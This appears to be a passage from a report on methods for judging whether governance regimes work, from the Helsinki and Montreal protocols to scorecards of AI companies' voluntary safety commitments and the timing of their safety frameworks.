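*Y* is the logarithm of a country's emissions, so Δ*Y* is roughly the percentage change in a year. Each country has its own trend, *g*, because signatories may already have been cutting emissions faster. *X* includes national income and population, and *v* is the unexplained part. *D* is 1 in the years when the protocol could affect a signatory and 0 otherwise, so *δ* is the yearly effect. They estimated that the Helsinki Protocol reduced emissions by about 3 per cent a year. That is a large effect, because over the eight years from signing to the deadline it would leave emissions about 22 per cent below the no-regime baseline.

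Emissions in one year resemble those of the year before, which can make an estimate look more certain than it is. To guard against this, Aakvik and Tjøtta assigned 1,000 made-up "placebo" protocols to countries and years at random and estimated the effect of each. The estimated effect of a real protocol should stand out from the placebo estimates, and it did in most of their calculations.

But this result may not have held up in their later work. Isaksen (2018) lists a 2011 paper by Aakvik and Tjøtta among the studies that find no effect of the Helsinki Protocol on sulphur emissions. Isaksen then estimated how emissions would have developed if countries had not ratified Helsinki or two later protocols on other pollutants. According to the summary by the London School of Economics, which published the study, the protocols led directly to "sizeable reductions".

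Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about a single protocol with one numerical target and decades of emissions data. Nobody seriously disputes that the signatories' emissions fell, so the disagreement is mostly about the baseline. Byrne (2015), in *The 1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution*, begins his assessment of the wider treaty by admitting that "there is no definitive approach".

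Difference-in-differences also requires two assumptions that no calculation can prove. The first is that signatories and non-signatories would have changed in the same way without the protocol, apart from differences the equation accounts for. The second is that signatories did not begin adjusting before they signed. If a government closes a coal plant in 1984 because it expects to sign in 1985, the method treats the closure as part of the country's ordinary trend and underestimates the protocol's effect.

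### Pooling many evaluations

Studies of a single protocol can disagree widely, so averaging across many treaties might cancel some of their errors. In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), Hoffman, Baral and colleagues went through 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative evaluations. Of these, 82 gave enough detail for pooling, providing 199 estimates of the effects of 53 treaties.

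The studies measured things as different as child labour and air pollution, so the team converted every result to a Z-statistic, which is an estimated effect divided by its standard error. An effect of 2 with a standard error of 1 has a Z of 2. If a researcher with more data finds the same effect with a standard error of 0.5, Z is 4, even though the treaty worked no better. The pooled figures therefore reflect how clearly researchers detected effects more than how large the effects were.

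Treaties on trade and finance consistently produced their intended results, but those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security did not. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with worse human rights practices and more child labour. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers, Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards and face few consequences for ignoring them. They acknowledge that some treaties outside trade and finance may have worked but not been studied well enough to show it.

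The researchers compared four features of treaty design within those fields: enforcement, and procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency. Only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was associated with better results. This is discouraging for AI governance, where oversight and transparency are far more common than penalties. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that new treaties outside trade and finance are "unlikely to be worth their considerable effort" unless they include enforcement.

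That advice is stronger than the evidence for it. Governments choose which treaties get penalties, and they may choose mainly those they are serious about. Such governments might have changed their behaviour without the penalties. Trade and finance treaties also make enforcement look less essential. Poirier said in an interview for Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that they succeeded with or without it, perhaps because members profit from keeping them. The finding in favour of enforcement is still worth taking seriously because it agrees with what Downs and colleagues predicted from theory and with the contrast between chemicals and nuclear power.

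The study's result on timing is harder to interpret. Treaties appeared to have their largest effects when governments signed them. Writing for Democracy Without Borders, Hoffman reported much smaller effects at ratification and none when treaties entered into force. Poirier and Hoffman think that negotiating and signing a treaty may itself change how governments behave. But if governments tend to sign just as they complete a reform, as von Stein found with the IMF's rule, an evaluation that measures change from the date of signature will count some of that reform as an effect of the treaty.

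### Marking rules and results separately

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, has tried to stop countries from getting credit for laws they don't use. Since 2013 its assessors have rated each country on both technical compliance and effectiveness. For technical compliance, they check whether its laws and institutions meet 40 recommendations, on a scale from compliant to non-compliant. For effectiveness, they visit the country and judge how far it achieves 11 outcomes, such as prosecuting money launderers and confiscating their profits, on a scale from low to high.

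The Cayman Islands scored extremely well on its laws and badly on their effectiveness. By the end of 2021, assessors had rated the territory compliant or largely compliant with all 40 FATF recommendations. Yet it was on the FATF's "grey list" of places under increased monitoring from February 2021 to October 2023, because of weaknesses in how it penalised firms and prosecuted money laundering. Its effectiveness marks, mostly moderate or low, came from a 2017 inspection. The FATF updates marks for laws between inspections but usually leaves effectiveness marks until the next full one, so some of the gap may have reflected old information.

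The same gap exists worldwide. The FATF reported in 2022 that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactory laws and rules, up from 36 per cent in 2012, but that their results lagged well behind.

The FATF uses "effectiveness" to mean how close a country comes to a desired result. In terms of the Oslo-Potsdam formula, its assessors compare actual performance with something like the optimum but leave out the no-regime baseline. A small country with honest banks and little dirty money could therefore get high marks even if the FATF had never influenced it. Assessors can use the FATF's two scales to identify a rule that exists only on paper, but not to show that a rule caused good conduct.

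### The Montreal Protocol

Environmental treaties fail on average, but at least one has been a great success. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries have phased out 98 per cent of ozone-damaging substances, according to *Lessons for COP30*. That figure alone doesn't show what the protocol contributed, and Downs and colleagues pointed out that most of the cuts they looked at came before ratification. The case for a real effect depends on several kinds of evidence that have accumulated since they wrote.

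Governments tightened the treaty in 1990 and 1992, requiring rich countries to stop producing chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main ozone-depleting chemicals, by 1996. Developing countries had until 2010, and a fund financed by rich countries helped them pay for the change. CFC use in each group fell broadly in line with its deadline, and in developing countries it was still growing in the early 1990s. If cheaper substitutes alone had caused the decline, the deadlines would have mattered less. But poorer countries often adopt new technology later anyway, so the difference in timing is good but not conclusive evidence that the treaty reduced CFC use.

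Scientists can also measure CFCs in the air without relying on governments' reports. In 2018 American government scientists found that emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities inspected factories and punished offenders, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply. Factories still had a reason to make CFC-11, but they largely stopped when enforcement improved.

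Estimating the full benefit of the Montreal Protocol requires a model of a world without it. In 2009, NASA scientists simulated such a world, assuming that production of ozone-destroying chemicals would grow by 3 per cent a year. In the simulation, about two-thirds of the ozone layer was gone by 2065. The chemistry is sound, but 3 per cent growth is a guess about what governments and companies would have done. They would surely have reacted as the ozone layer thinned, so the simulation probably exaggerates the treaty's effect. The benefit would still be large under a much less alarming baseline.

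### Tracing a single decision

DuPont, the largest producer of ozone-depleting CFCs, announced on 24 March 1988 that it would stop making them. This was one company's decision, so researchers can't explain it by comparing hundreds of similar cases. Political scientists instead use process tracing, which means examining the evidence about one case to see which explanation it fits. Stephen Van Evera named two of its main tests in the 1990s.

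A **hoop test** looks for evidence that would almost certainly exist if an explanation were true. Its absence counts heavily against the explanation, but its presence proves little, because other explanations may pass the same test. A **smoking-gun test** looks for evidence that would be very unlikely to exist unless the explanation were true. Finding it strongly supports the explanation. Failing to find it does little to weaken the explanation, because such evidence is usually missing even when the explanation is true.

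Some invented probabilities show the difference. Start with a 50 per cent chance that an explanation is right.

| | Chance of the evidence if the explanation is true | Chance if it is false | Belief after finding it | Belief after failing to find it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hoop test** | 95% | 50% | 66% | 9% |
| **Smoking-gun test** | 20% | 1% | 95% | 45% |

When DuPont announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, the Montreal Protocol required rich countries only to halve their use by the end of the century. The claim that DuPont stopped because the treaty required it to therefore fails a hoop test, a check for evidence that must exist if an explanation is true. A more modest explanation is that the prospect of international rules made substitutes worth developing, which made it affordable for DuPont to abandon CFCs. If so, DuPont should have been working on substitutes before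 its announcement. It had resumed that research in 1986, when regulation began to look likely, so this explanation passes, although a company worried only about the science might have done the same.

On 4 March 1988, DuPont's chief executive told three US senators that the science did not justify dramatic cuts. The Senate approved the Montreal Protocol on 14 March. The next day, a scientific panel led by NASA reported that the ozone layer had already thinned over the northern hemisphere, including the United States. On 24 March, DuPont reversed its position, citing the science.

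The letter of 4 March shows DuPont's position less than three weeks before the reversal, which makes it hard to argue that the company had long ago decided to stop and was waiting for a convenient moment. But the Senate vote and the panel's report came a day apart, so the dates can't show which of them influenced the decision. A memo from that week in which managers said they would have continued but for the panel's findings would come close to proving that the findings caused the reversal. The public announcement is weaker evidence, since a company that expected to profit from selling substitutes would also have preferred to credit the science.

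### Applying the methods to AI developers

The small number of AI developers is the most serious obstacle to studying them in these ways. Suppose eleven of twelve developers sign an agreement, and the other tests its models least. If signing made no difference, the probability that the outsider would come last is 1 in 12, or about 8 per cent. Researchers usually want that figure to be below 5 per cent, but it would stay the same however little the outsider tested. With two outsiders in the bottom two places, the probability is 1 in 66, or about 1.5 per cent. Counting every model separately doesn't help much, because the same managers decide how to test all of a company's models.

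If non-signatories copy the signatories, they are also a poor guide to what would have happened without the regime. Suppose signatories go from two weeks of external testing to five, while a non-signatory goes from two to four because its customers have started asking why it tests less than its rivals. A difference-in-differences estimate would then put the agreement's effect at one week. If every company would otherwise have stayed at two weeks, the agreement actually added three weeks at the signatories and two at the non-signatory. Some non-signatories are also subject to much of the same regime. Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice in 2025, but the AI Act still applies to it.

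AI companies often know about new rules in advance, because they comment on draft laws and help write voluntary commitments. Halden AI, for example, might learn in January that a law will require three weeks of testing from the following January, and extend its testing from one week to three in June. A comparison of the months just before and just after the law takes effect would show no change. A researcher could instead measure from when the first draft appeared, but then anything else that happened in the meantime could also have caused the change.

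Other governance measures can be introduced in the meantime. The EU published its Code of Practice on 10 July 2025, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August, and California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September. If a developer expanded its testing that October, a researcher could not tell from the timing which of the three was responsible. Comparing companies would not help either if the same ones were subject to all three. The researcher might do better to estimate the combined effect, though that is less useful to a government deciding which measure to keep.

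King and Lenox could compare pollution over ten years because a pound of arsenic was as poisonous in 1996 as in 1987. How much protection three weeks of testing gives depends on the model, and a company might well test a more dangerous model for longer without any outside pressure. Testing would then increase with the models' capabilities even without governance, and an analyst who simply compared it with past testing would attribute the increase to governance. If governance improves but the danger grows faster, the same comparison could make useful rules look ineffective.

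Pooling studies will not solve these problems soon. Hoffman and colleagues had 82 usable evaluations of 53 treaties. Ten studies of AI commitments would probably examine the same few companies and repeat the same mistakes. The FATF's two scales are easier to borrow in principle, but its assessors work from a common list of 40 recommendations and can question officials and banks in person. Assessors of AI companies would need comparable access and would still have to estimate the baseline separately.

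Randomised experiments would avoid many of these difficulties, but nobody can randomly assign treaties to governments or safety commitments to companies. *Experimentally Testing the Effectiveness of Human Rights Treaties* describes a more modest use of experiments, testing the mechanisms by which a treaty might work. Researchers could tell some randomly chosen employees or customers that a developer had broken a safety promise and see whether they became less willing to work for it or buy from it. Finding that they did could make it more plausible that promises restrain companies, but it would not show that any particular promise had done so.

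Process tracing is the most promising of these methods for AI because it does not need a large number of companies. It does need evidence that distinguishes the patchwork from rival causes. For example, Halden might postpone a model after a government institute finds a fault. A large customer, lawyers worried about liability, senior researchers or a public incident at a competitor may also have pushed Halden towards the delay. Several of these may have acted at once, and any one might have been enough. In that case, the institute could have influenced the discussion even though the delay would have happened without it.

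Outsiders can run some hoop tests with public dates. If Halden had announced the postponement before the institute received the model, the institute's tests could not have caused it, though the prospect of them might have. Smoking guns are usually in internal messages, board minutes and launch calendars. A document that emerges from a lawsuit or an official inquiry is stronger evidence than one the company chooses to publish, because a company would release a memo that made it look responsible and withhold the others. DuPont's letter of 4 March 1988 became public because its chief executive had sent it to senators who were pressing him to stop production.

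## Scorecards of promises made since 2023

Documents like DuPont's letter rarely reach the public while a decision is still recent. Outsiders have therefore mostly judged AI companies by what the companies publish, and several groups have used that material to score them. The most detailed scorecards cover the companies' 2023 promises to the White House, their general safety practices up to June 2026, and a 2024 accord on elections.

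### Sixteen companies and the White House

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had made eight voluntary commitments. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed that September, and Apple in July 2024. The companies promised to red-team their models, having people attack them in search of dangerous behaviour, and to share information about risks. They also promised to reward outsiders who report flaws and to protect their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief would need to run it. The other four commitments were to mark AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on models, research risks to society, and use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change. The White House did not set up a way to monitor whether the companies kept these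 commitments.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each. A company got a 1 if they found one of its own public documents showing that it had done what the indicator described, and a 0 otherwise. They gathered documents up to 31 December 2024 and ignored press reports, leaks and outside analysis, so the scorecard measures disclosure.

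Two of the researchers scored every case separately and agreed on 363 of the 480. They call this substantial agreement, which is a little generous. About half of the final scores are 1s, so two people guessing at that rate would have agreed about half the time. The scorers' agreement was roughly halfway between that level and perfect. Much of the disagreement came from the wording of the commitments. For example, it is hard to say what a company must do to have "advanced privacy".

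OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83.3 per cent, followed by Anthropic (80.0), Google (76.7) and Microsoft (73.3). Apple came last with 13.3 per cent. Wang and colleagues report an average of 53.3 per cent in the full paper of September 2025, which matches the published scores, but 52 per cent in the abstract for the conference proceedings.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights. Their average score is 17 per cent in the abstract but 22.9 per cent in the results section, because only the higher figure includes three points that Palantir got by default. The detailed scores give it those points because the researchers did not think it was a frontier developer. Companies whose models produce no sound or pictures also got four points by default for marking AI-generated content, so Palantir got half of its 14 points by default.

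### Scoring one indicator

The White House text includes "a robust insider threat detection program", which would help a company catch an employee trying to steal model weights. Wang and colleagues gave the point to any company that published evidence of such a programme for its models or AI services, without trying to judge whether the programme was robust.

Anthropic got a 1 because its safety framework mentions an insider risk programme, and Palantir got a 1 by default. OpenAI got a 0 with the note "No evidence found", although the source listed beside the note is an article titled "OpenAI is Hiring Someone to Investigate its Own Employees". That job suggests OpenAI had such a programme or was building one, but the researchers' rules did not allow an outside article to earn the point. Amazon got a 0 because the researchers found nothing specific to its Nova models. Salesforce sells insider-threat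 detection to its customers, but it got a 0 because it had not clearly said that it used the service to protect its own AI.

None of these zeros shows that a company broke its promise. The company may have no programme, or it may keep its programme secret, which can be sensible when the details would help a thief. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. Companies also got some zeros on less secret subjects because they disclosed too little. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but got no point for them because it did not show that they covered the required risks.

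A score of 1 doesn't show when a company started doing something. The researchers looked for documents themselves and also used an AI search tool. They asked the tool what each company had done "since the beginning of 2023", which was about six months before any company signed. OpenAI earned both points for bug bounties (rewards for reporting faults) with a programme it had launched in April 2023. It could hardly have launched the programme to keep a promise it made in July, though the promise may have given it a reason to keep the programme running.

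It is also doubtful that the programme deserved both points. According to Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* (2024), the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman found that OpenAI's bounty excluded problems with its models. Wang and colleagues credit OpenAI with extending the bounty to model problems, but the source they cite is the original 2023 announcement. Overall, Stein-Perlman thought most companies technically met most of the commitments, often weakly, because the wording was so loose that a bounty with many exclusions would arguably comply.

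A company can also disclose its work well while behaving questionably. OpenAI got all three points for red-teaming, two for its published account of testing its late-2024 model o1 and one for setting up a network of outside experts. Earlier that year, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI squeezed its internal tests of another model, GPT-4o, into one week. According to Transformer, an OpenAI whistleblower told the newspaper that the company planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. Wang and colleagues credited helpful steps even where a company was also doing something that worked against them. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although they note that the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse.

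Some indicators could reveal much more about restraint than others. Every company got the point for reporting what its models can do, but companies advertise those abilities anyway to sell their models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, by agreeing to give the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. This was new conduct, since the institute did not exist when they made their commitments. But they might have agreed even without their 2023 promises, because the institute asked them to or because they wanted influence over a new regulator.

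### Why early signatories scored higher

The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0 per cent, and those that signed in September averaged 44.6 per cent. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier AI safety, averaged 74.4 per cent, against 40.7 per cent for the other ten companies. The two comparisons largely overlap because the forum's six members were all the July signatories except Inflection. Inflection scored 36.7 per cent, below the September average, but Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff in March 2024, so the score is weak evidence of how early signing affects companies outside the forum.

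The scoring slightly favours forum members. All six got points for sharing information with other companies and for belonging to a body that shares information on risks, largely because they were in the forum. But without those two indicators, the gap between members and the rest shrinks only from about 34 percentage points to about 30.

The remaining gap fits restraint and selection equally well. The July signatories had lived with the commitments for longer and received more press attention, so they may have worked harder to keep them. But a company that already tested its models and published the results had little to lose by signing first, and would have scored well anyway. Wang and colleagues lean towards selection. Both groups had more than 15 months between signing and scoring, and the researchers suggest that the first group's business practices were closer to the commitments. Money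 probably matters too, since most of the forum's members are very large companies that can easily pay people to write policies and reports.

The forum's own origin is ambiguous in the same way. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, the same month they promised the White House that they would establish or join such a body. The promise may have led them to create the forum, or they may equally have promised something they already planned to do.

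Wang and colleagues can't tell from their data whether the commitments changed companies' behaviour, because they scored only signatories, and scored them only once. Suppose one company met 23 of the indicators before it signed and 25 at the end of 2024, while another went from 5 to 15. The commitments may have changed the second company far more, but it would score 50 per cent and the first would score 83. The nearest thing to a non-signatory in the data is Apple, which signed only five months before the cut-off. It scored 13 per cent, against an average of 56 for the other fifteen companies, but this is weak evidence that the commitments worked, because Apple was also late to generative AI and is famously secretive.

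A better design would score the same companies on documents from before July 2023 and add developers that never signed, such as xAI and Mistral. This would give a rough baseline for how developers behave without the commitments, though comparing a dozen very different companies would be difficult.

### The AI Safety Index

The White House scorecard covers only what companies promised and then published. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), released in July, reports seven reviewers' judgments of nine companies' safety practices, whether or not the companies had promised them. The institute gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from model cards, research papers, test results and news reports. It also surveyed the companies about matters they seldom discuss in public, such as whistleblower protection.

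The institute sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The reviewers gave each company a letter grade in each domain, with written reasons. They graded against absolute standards and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential, so a reader can't tell whether a C means the reviewers agreed or some gave a B and others a D.

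| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score in summer 2026 (A = 4.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 |

Anthropic's best grade was a B+ for information sharing. No company scored above a D+ on existential safety, which concerns controlling AI far more capable than today's.

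Letter grades can make small changes look large. The Future of Life Institute appears to round down, since Anthropic's 2.66 earned a C+ and a B- is worth 2.7. OpenAI's 2.28 was 0.02 short of a C+, so its fall from a C+ to a C may mean almost nothing. xAI's fall is more substantial. If the institute also rounded down in winter, xAI needed at least 1.0 for its D and has since lost at least a third of a grade point. The institute found no evidence that xAI has a meaningful safety team, or any procedure by which crossing a danger threshold would affect a release.

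A grade can also rise because a company reveals more about what it already does. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five companies answered the survey for the first time in the winter 2025 edition. Some of the practices they described were presumably already in place.

The Index measures expert opinion about companies' texts, disclosures and conduct. The reviewers considered how precisely a company's framework defines its thresholds, as well as its dealings with armed forces and, for four companies, the weakening of their pause pledges. This breadth prevents a company from getting a good grade merely by publishing a lot, but it also makes it hard to trace why an overall grade changed. The reviewers are well qualified, but several have publicly called for much stronger control of AI, and a different panel might reasonably have graded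 more leniently.

Mistral, which came last, publishes the weights of many of its models for anyone to download and run. Such a company can object that the method penalises open-weight developers. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't monitor how they use it or take it back, so it can't offer some safeguards that closed companies can. In the White House scorecard, for example, Meta and Stability AI got no credit for weight security, even though the commitment covers only "proprietary and unreleased" weights and both companies had published the weights of the models the researchers judged them on.

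Openness can't explain most of Mistral's F, however. The institute's first recommendation to Mistral is to publish a full safety framework, which a company can do whether or not it releases its weights. The reviewers also criticised Mistral's leaders for playing down the risks of frontier AI, something any developer can avoid.

Like the FATF's assessors, the reviewers compared performance with an ideal and did not estimate what it would have been without the regime. The institute comes closest to discussing causes when it attributes the ratings of Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai largely to Chinese regulation and not to the companies' own leadership. It means this as a criticism, but if Chinese rules made these companies adopt safeguards they would otherwise have skipped, the rules were effective. The institute doesn't identify the safeguards or explain how it ruled out other causes.

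The institute hopes that comparing companies in public will push them to improve, which makes the Index a small part of the governance patchwork. The Index lists changes that each company could make to raise its score "with relatively modest effort". If Meta's next grade rises because it followed this advice, the Index may well have influenced Meta. It would be less clear that the Index restrained Meta, since the changes are supposed to take fairly little effort.

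### The election accord and the companies' replies

In February 2024, technology companies signed an accord at the Munich Security Conference to combat deceptive AI content in that year's elections. O'Brien and Swenson (2024) reported in *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* that the companies promised to take "reasonable precautions". The Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* lists 27 signatories and includes a pledge of transparency.

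The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested that pledge by looking at what the companies reported in response to three requests. Senator Mark Warner wrote to them in May 2024, the accord's website invited progress updates for that September, and the center asked all 27 for information in December. The center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) found that 85 per cent had answered the senator, but fewer than half had sent an update to the website or replied to the center. On average, the companies addressed 66.4 per cent of the accord's eight commitments.

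The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) rated each commitment as met, partly met, or not met, relying entirely on the companies' own accounts. Google received two different ratings for its commitment to public education. Its website update said in general terms that it supported media literacy, which earned a rating of partly met. Its letter to Warner named specific programmes and €25 million of spending, which earned a rating of met. Each company's overall result used its best rating from its three opportunities to report, so a vague update did not lower the result if another reply was detailed.

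Companies that had not submitted a report received 65.5 per cent of the "not met" ratings. The rest went to companies whose reports left out the commitment. None of these ratings establishes a breach, because each reflects only missing information. Anthropic, for example, got "not met" for public education because its letter to Warner covered only the other seven commitments.

The replies the center received in December and January are more informative than the ratings. It had asked companies for "the specific actions your company has taken to align with" their commitments, and asked some about the White House promises too. Schrantz (2025) replied for Amazon twelve days after the deadline, describing red-teaming, watermarks and membership of industry bodies, but did not mention elections. She wrote that Amazon continued to invest in safety "in line with those commitments". This claim of compliance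 would be just as true if Amazon had planned all those investments before it signed. The chip designer Arm wrote that it "continues to work" on standards for tracing the origin of digital content. ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, replied on the day it received the request with a link to an update it had already published.

Google answered at length on the White House commitments and introduced them as "Building on work that we started back in 2014". It also said it had limited the election questions its Gemini chatbot would answer. This made the product less useful, so it looks more like restraint than most of what the companies reported. But Google had announced the limits in December 2023, two months before the accord, so at most the prospect of an accord could have influenced them. The White House commitments came early enough to have played a part, and Google's fear that the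 chatbot would misinform voters during a campaign could have too.

The companies were unlikely to clear this up, because the center asked what they had done to meet their commitments, not what they would have done otherwise. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report about six months after making a commitment, partly to clarify whether they acted differently than they might have without it. They also praise a web page on which Anthropic matches each of its commitments to the actions it has taken, and want other companies to copy it. Such a page makes compliance easier to check, but it doesn't show that a commitment led to an action, since the company may have taken that action years before making the commitment.

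A useful report would say when each practice began, what the company had planned before it signed, and what the change cost. Companies would be tempted to exaggerate how much they had changed, as they now exaggerate how well they comply. The Brennan Center proposes that signatories pay into a common fund for independent audits, overseen by a board of outside experts. The auditors would check compliance. If they could also see budgets and plans from before the signing, they could check a company's account of what it changed.

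## Company safety frameworks: timing and rewording

A company's plans from before it signed a commitment are usually private. But its safety framework has a public date, and outsiders can compare the wording of each revision with the previous version. If a company publishes its framework days before a deadline it agreed to, the deadline probably influenced the date. If it deletes a promise shortly before keeping it would become burdensome, the deletion is some evidence of how much the promise could have restrained it.

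### What companies promised at Seoul

Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the UK government published on 21 May 2024. Each promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next AI summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable, describe the safeguards that would keep risks below them, and explain what the company would do if a model crossed a threshold. "In the extreme", the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep the risks below the thresholds.

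That last clause was a pledge to pause, with no exception for what rivals might be doing. But each company chose its own thresholds and could change its approach later if it published its reasons. Companies that missed the deadline faced no penalty.

### When the frameworks appeared

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023 and tracks which companies have published one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts four companies that joined the commitments after Seoul, bringing the number of signatories to twenty. Twelve of the twenty had published a framework by December 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published nothing and two, IBM and Samsung, that had published something narrower.

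| Signatory | First framework | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19 September 2023 | Before Seoul |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Before Seoul |
| Google DeepMind | 17 May 2024 | Four days before Seoul |
| Naver, Magic* | Summer 2024 | Months before the deadline |
| Meta | 3 February 2025 | A week before the deadline |
| Amazon, Cohere, G42, Microsoft | February 2025 | Around the deadline |
| xAI | February 2025 | Around the deadline, but only a draft |
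| Nvidia* | By March 2025 | Apparently just after the deadline |
| IBM | None | Summarised its existing AI governance |
| Samsung | None for frontier AI | Published a framework for AI that runs on its devices |
| Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu (now Z.ai), 01.AI*, Minimax* | None | Never, on METR's list |

*Joined after the Seoul summit.

Seven of the original sixteen signatories published their first framework after signing, and six of those seven did so in February 2025. If each company had been equally likely to publish in any of the nine months from June 2024 to February 2025, the chance of at least six publishing in February would be about 1 in 84,000. The deadline almost certainly influenced when most of them published.

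It is harder to tell whether those companies would have published a framework without the commitment. Microsoft, for instance, might have finished its framework in November and held it back for the summit, in which case the deadline delayed publication. Or, without the commitment, it might have waited until the summer of 2025, when the EU's Code of Practice came out, in which case the commitment brought publication forward by a few months.

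All twelve companies on METR's list had signed. The Future of Life Institute found in its July 2026 Index that DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, which had not signed, had not published frameworks. Signing may have led companies to publish, or the companies that signed may have already been more likely to do so.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when they promised to publish them, so for these three the promise confirmed an existing practice. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) states that it "helps satisfy" the company's Seoul commitments. That is fair, but Anthropic had published the first version eight months before it made those commitments.

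Google DeepMind's date is more ambiguous. It may well have published on 17 May because it knew the Seoul commitments were coming on the 21st. Seoul can't have caused the first version of Anthropic's policy, but earlier parts of the governance patchwork might have influenced it. Anthropic published that version two months after signing the White House commitments and six weeks before the Bletchley summit.

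The deadline had little effect on the companies at the bottom of the table. Mistral published no framework for the summit, even though it was held in Paris, where the company is based. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still recommending that Mistral and Z.ai publish one.

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the original sixteen companies nine days after the deadline. It found that ten had not publicly fulfilled the whole promise. Six got an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. Six of the sixteen had no frontier framework at all, so about four of the ten, including Meta and xAI, had published one that the group thought fell short. The grades are one organisation's opinion, but anyone can check which companies published a framework.

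### Did the companies copy one another?

Anthropic explains the spread of frameworks differently. In its February 2026 account of the policy's achievements, it claimed that the policy had encouraged other developers to adopt similar standards, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had done so "within a few months" (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI took three months and DeepMind eight. Anthropic had hoped for this "race to the top", in which companies compete to have better safeguards.

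By late May 2024, the best-known developers in the field had published three frameworks that other companies could copy. Only Naver and Magic published frameworks over the next eight months, and then six companies did so in one month. If copying had set the dates, we would expect frameworks to appear gradually after the early examples. METR's researchers compared three frameworks in August 2024 and had twelve to compare by March 2025.

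The companies that published safety frameworks in February could have copied one another's timing. Once Meta published on the 3rd, the others would have looked bad if they had arrived in Paris without one. But a large company would struggle to write a framework and get legal approval for it in a week, so most must have been working on theirs already.

Copying explains the frameworks' contents much better. METR found that all twelve described safeguards for released models, some accountability and a process for updates, and nine had thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In the Seoul commitments, companies agreed to much the same structure that Anthropic had published in 2023, with thresholds that trigger safeguards. The early frameworks probably supplied the template, and the commitments probably gave slower companies a reason to adopt it by a particular date. This is a real effect of the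 patchwork, though publishing a document takes a large company very little effort.

### What the frameworks contain

Several companies met the deadline with frameworks that left out things they had promised. The commitments explicitly asked for thresholds, but METR found none in the frameworks of Naver, Cohere and Nvidia. Only six of the twelve frameworks contained conditions for halting both development and deployment. Three of those were from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had frameworks before Seoul. Of the nine companies that wrote theirs afterwards, only Meta, G42 and Microsoft included both. The commitments therefore seem to have been more effective at getting companies to publish frameworks than at getting them to include pause pledges.

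In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the non-profit SaferAI examined the same twelve companies' frameworks in more detail. They took their standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria and gave a quotation and reasons for each score. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and responds to risks, and who makes the decisions.

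Anthropic got the highest score, 34 per cent, and Cohere the lowest, 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. Low scores are unsurprising when the standard comes from industries that have had decades to develop their methods, and SaferAI's own researchers helped to write the standard. The comparison with what other AI companies had already promised is therefore more informative. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company matching the best score achieved on each criterion would get 54 per cent, three times the median.

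The gap was widest for governance, where the best existing practices would score 75 per cent and the median company scored 20. Only Anthropic documented a dedicated risk executive in any detail, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Companies don't need a breakthrough in AI testing to appoint an auditor, so technical uncertainty is a poor excuse for those scores.

Like the White House scorecard, this one measures what companies have written, not how they behave.

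### Promises that nobody can break

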